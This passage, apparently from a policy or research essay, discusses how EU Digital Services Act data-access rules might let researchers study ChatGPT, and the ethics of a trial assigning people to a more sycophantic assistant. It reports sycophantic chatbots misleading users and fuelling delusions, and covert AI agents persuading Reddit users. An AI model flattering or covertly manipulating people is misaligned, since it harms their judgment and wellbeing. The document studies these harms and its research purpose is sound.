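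European law may soon open up some of the companies' own data. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, puts extra duties on the largest search engines, and the European Commission added ChatGPT to that group on 31 August 2026. Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that it was the first AI chatbot to be added. According to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with these duties, which include assessing risks to elections and to users' mental well-being.

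Article 40 of the law gives researchers two routes to data. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that helps to supervise ChatGPT, explains that researchers can apply directly to the company for publicly accessible data or seek vetted status for further access. To get vetted status, they must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks or the measures against them, and publish their results free of charge (European Commission, 2025). The public route is of little use for studying private chats. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the group AlgorithmWatch is already using the vetted route to study an AI product, Google's AI Overviews.

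It is unclear whether the vetted route covers ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, cites a Politico report that the designation leaves them largely uncovered. The law should cover a request for the names of local candidates, but it may not cover a discussion about whom to vote for. However, the law requires OpenAI to assess its search engine's "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could be one. It is doubtful that the law covers the landlord's conversations about the cap, unless ChatGPT searches the web to answer him.

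ChatGPT infers some of what it stores in users' memory profiles, and Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* finds it unclear whether researchers can demand inferred data. Even if they can, they would get only records, because Article 40 doesn't let them decide which users get which model, as an experiment would require.

Article 38 of the law could also help with experiments, because it requires very large services that use recommender systems to offer an option that isn't based on profiling. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that persistent memory should count as profiling, and that a way to switch it off could satisfy the rule. If regulators agree, the law will require a memory-off setting in Europe, and researchers could pay people to use it without asking OpenAI,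 as Gauthier and colleagues did with X's two feeds.

### The ethics of assigning people to a more sycophantic assistant

In the proposed trial, half of the participants would spend eight weeks with an assistant that the researchers expect to mislead them somewhat. The known average harms are modest. In the three-week trial, people with the agreeable chatbot ended slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one. But averages are a poor guide to rare cases, and some people have developed delusions in long conversations with sycophantic chatbots. A trial should therefore exclude people with a history of psychosis or mania, watch for signs of crisis, and set rules in advance for when to withdraw someone.

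Consent has to cover what is being tested. Researchers can tell participants that the assistants differ in how readily they agree without telling them which one they have. This warning may shrink the effect by making participants a little more sceptical, but that is acceptable. By contrast, researchers at the University of Zurich covertly ran AI agents on a Reddit debating forum, whose moderators denounced the experiment as unauthorised. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) studies the tactics those agents used before the experiment was discontinued.

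People outside the trial have interests too. Garimella found that, among users with saved memories, more than one in four had memories containing identifying details about other people. If a participant asks about a row with his tenant, the experiment may make the participant less willing to apologise, and the tenant hasn't agreed to it. Participants also vote, so the researchers shouldn't run the rent-cap trial in a city that is about to decide on a cap, even if they reinforce both sides equally.

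The simplest safeguard is to make the high-agreement assistant no more sycophantic than products people already use and the other assistant less sycophantic, so that nobody gets a worse assistant than they could have had anyway. The Meta team made a similar choice when it reduced like-minded content on Facebook instead of adding to it. This design has less statistical power, since halving the difference between the two versions would probably halve the effect and quadruple the required sample. Among existing users, the trial would also measure only the effect of reducing agreement. Recruiting people who are new to assistants would avoid this second limitation, but it would raise the ethical problem again because the researchers would be introducing them to a product that may harm them. Those participants should get the low-agreement version when the trial ends, along with an explanation of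 what the other version tended to leave out.
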